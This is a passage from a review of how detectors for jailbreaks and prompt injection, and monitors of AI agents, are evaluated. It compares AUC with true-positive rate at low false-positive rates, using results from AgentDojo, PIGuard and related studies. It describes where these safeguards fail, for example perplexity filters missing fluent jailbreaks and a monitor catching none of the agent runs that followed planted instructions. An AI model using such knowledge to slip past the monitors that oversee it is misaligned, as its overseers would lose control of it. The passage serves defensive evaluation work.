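At a false positive rate of 1%, the best internal detector caught 42% of attacks on average, and a detector with a higher AUC could catch fewer attacks. On Llama-2, MTK had an average AUC of 0.935 and windowed perplexity only 0.574, yet MTK caught 12.5% of attacks on average and windowed perplexity caught 17.1%. Perplexity is almost useless against fluent jailbreaks, but it catches every SAA attack because it gives their strange strings higher scores than any benign prompt.

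MTK's results also depend on its reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew them at random many times for Mistral. The average AUC stayed fairly stable, but the TPR for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. They then replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA. On Llama-3, this raised the TPR for SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered the average for the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, it lowered the TPR for SAA and reduced the average for the other families from 47% to under 10%. An operator who changes the reference prompts to catch one kind of attack therefore has to test every other kind again.

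These results are for published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably evade detection more often. They also count attack prompts whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate a particular company's traffic, and an automatic process produced WildChat's benign labels.

### Two suffixes with the same AUC

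AUC can also hide a large difference between two versions of the same probe. *Prompted to Discriminate* adds a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input, and reads the model's activations at the end of the instruction. The two classes are called "malicious" and "benign" in one version and "A" and "B" in the other. The table gives the results for Llama, averaged over nine collections of malicious prompts not used to train the probes, with HarmBench also shown separately.

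| Suffix | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC, HarmBench | TPR at 1% FPR, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 31% | 0.809 | 24% |
| A/B | 0.934 | 22% | 0.900 | 4.5% |
| Malicious/benign | 0.936 | 51% | 0.911 | 45% |

By AUC, the two suffixes are equally good, and both are clearly better than no suffix. At an FPR of 1%, the meaningful labels raise the TPR by 20 points and the empty ones lower it by 8. The meaningful labels did better in all nine collections, but this is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because every comparison uses the same benign prompts and a few odd ones could affect them all. On Gemma, the meaningful labels also did better in all nine collections, but by only 7 points on average. On Qwen, there was almost no difference.

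Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 shows only part of the improvement. On Gemma, the two suffixes raised AUC by about 3 points but accuracy by only 1.8 to 2.8 points. The paper concludes that researchers should use a measure that needs no threshold to compare such probes.

### Agents that face many checks

False alarms add up when a monitor checks an AI agent several times during one task. If each check has an FPR of 5% and the checks are independent, ten checks will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To keep the rate at 5% per task, each check would need an FPR of about 0.5%.

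Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tests monitors at thresholds fixed in advance. One monitor, which combines a model's activations with features of the text, recognises high-stakes messages with an AUC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep the FPR below 5%, it caught 64% of the high-stakes messages. The TPR was this low partly because Gao set a cautious threshold, having only 69 ordinary messages to set it with and wanting 95% confidence of staying within the limit. As a result, the FPR on the test was only 0.7%. Under the normal model, the same AUC would give a TPR of about 78% at an FPR of exactly 5%.

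Gao's method needs at least 59 independent benign cases for an FPR limit of 5%, by the same calculation that gave 299 for a limit of 1%. One test, with agents that use a web browser, had only 23 benign cases for setting the threshold, so Gao did not set one, rather than report an FPR of zero from a monitor that never raised an alarm.

The monitors did worst on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents come across planted instructions while using tools. One monitor had an AUC of 0.922 on single attempts at a task. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of ten, and in 38 cases the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once. At the 5% limit on false alarms, that monitor caught none of the 38. At a 10% limit, two other monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, the probability of a rate of at least 18.7% would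 have been about 0.2%. The test fell slightly short of the 40 positive cases Gao had required in advance.

In one experiment, AUC and TPR moved in opposite directions. Gao trained a refusal-predicting monitor to rank well only at FPRs up to 10%. AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the TPR rose from 78% to 81% and the measured FPR fell. Gao treats this result as exploratory, having already seen the test results. A version aimed at 5% lowered the TPR from 72% to 57%.

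Detectors can also raise false alarms on text that hardly resembles a prompt. *Passing the Test You Trained On* runs fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of an agent's tools. Replaying each benchmark's correct solutions without any attack produced outputs that are certain to be harmless, and the detectors' FPRs on these outputs ranged from 0% to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message that only confirmed a password change.

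| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Tasks with a false alarm | TPR at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | TPR at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. BIPIA is a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code, and PIGuard's training data included 1,116 inputs from it. PIGuard's 95.1% is accurate for BIPIA but is almost no guide to its performance on AgentDojo. A TPR at a fixed FPR, like an AUC, describes performance on one set of attacks and one set of benign inputs.

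The detectors ranked in much the same order by FPR on AgentDojo and a second agent benchmark, τ-bench (Kendall's rank correlation 0.67), but their order by TPR was much less consistent (0.28). Tests on ordinary writing could not replace tests on agent data, since ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 67% of τ-bench's tool outputs.

### Should AUC be the main measure?

Critics of AUC want papers to lead with TPR at a stated low FPR. The argument is best known from research on membership inference, where an attacker tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both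 have the same balanced accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to privacy. They also tested an attack that had a balanced accuracy of 60% but identified no training records at an FPR of 0.1%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, because AUC mostly reflects FPRs too high to be useful. They also recommend plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which make low rates visible. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) makes a similar case for anomaly detection, where the events of interest are also rare. Prompt filters and the privacy attacks that Carlini and colleagues study both need a low FPR, but a filter needs a much higher TPR, since catching 0.1% of harmful prompts is worthless while exposing 0.1% of people is a successful attack.

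AUC's defenders reply that people often don't know in advance which threshold they will use. According to *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, people rarely know beforehand how serious each type of error will be or what the class ratio will be, and both can change over time. The paper accepts that the classifier with the highest AUC may not be the best for particular conditions, but says any single-number measure has this limitation. The same applies to TPR at 1% FPR, which may not help a company that needs an FPR of 0.01%.

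*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves that expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises if the share of cases flagged is chosen uniformly at random. This result is closely related to the earlier formula for AUC as an average of TPR − FPR. The assumption fits prompt filters poorly because it makes flagging 90% of all prompts as likely as flagging 1%. A company knows it will flag few prompts, even if it hasn't chosen an exact threshold.

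Some defences of AUC concern class imbalance. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reject the claim that ROC curves are unsuitable when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the area under the precision–recall curve, which average precision estimates, is not generally better under class imbalance. They add that it can favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. Both papers are good replies to proposals to replace AUC with average precision, but neither shows that AUC describes a detector's performance at an FPR of 1%.

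A more serious objection to the critics is that estimates at a low FPR are noisy. If a detector flags five of 500 benign prompts, the measured FPR is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. On a curve as steep as MTK's for SAA on Llama-2, an error of that size could make the detector appear to catch nearly all harmful prompts or almost none. *Prompted to Discriminate* uses AUC as its main measure and describes TPR at 1% FPR as a single operating point with high variance.

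*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* shows how much TPR at a low FPR can vary. One of its test sets has only 40 benign prompts, so 1% of them is less than one prompt, and TPR at 1% FPR depends on the one or two that score highest. Across three random splits of the data, a detector based on the language model RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.982 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but its TPR at 1% FPR was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. On another test set, whose prompts stayed the same across runs, a second detector's TPR at 5% FPR was 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.37. That variation comes from training on different prompts, so a larger test set would not remove it.

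Using more benign prompts reduces sampling noise. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 9,500 benign prompts, and an FPR of 0.1% takes about 96,000. Researchers seldom have that many, but a company with real user traffic does, and it can start estimating the FPR without labels. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1% flags 1.07% of all traffic, which is close to the FPR. With the same TPR and an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag 0.17%, and someone would have to check the flagged prompts to find the true FPR.

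A common compromise is the partial AUC, the area under the part of the ROC curve where the FPR is acceptable. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends it, but *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons based on it may lack statistical power and can depend strongly on the FPR range chosen. For the detector in the opening example, the average TPR is 0% over FPRs up to 1% and 60% over FPRs up to 5%.

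*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) criticises AUC for involving no threshold, and TPR at a fixed FPR for usually relying on a threshold chosen with the test data, which nobody can do in practice. The paper recommends fixing the threshold during development and then measuring the average cost of the resulting decisions, with a separate cost for each kind of error. The experiments on new traffic support fixing the threshold in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* sets its 1% thresholds on the same benign outputs it tests, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues and Gao could discover that a false positive rate limited to 5% had risen to 27%, and one limited to 10% had risen to 20%, only because they fixed their thresholds beforehand.
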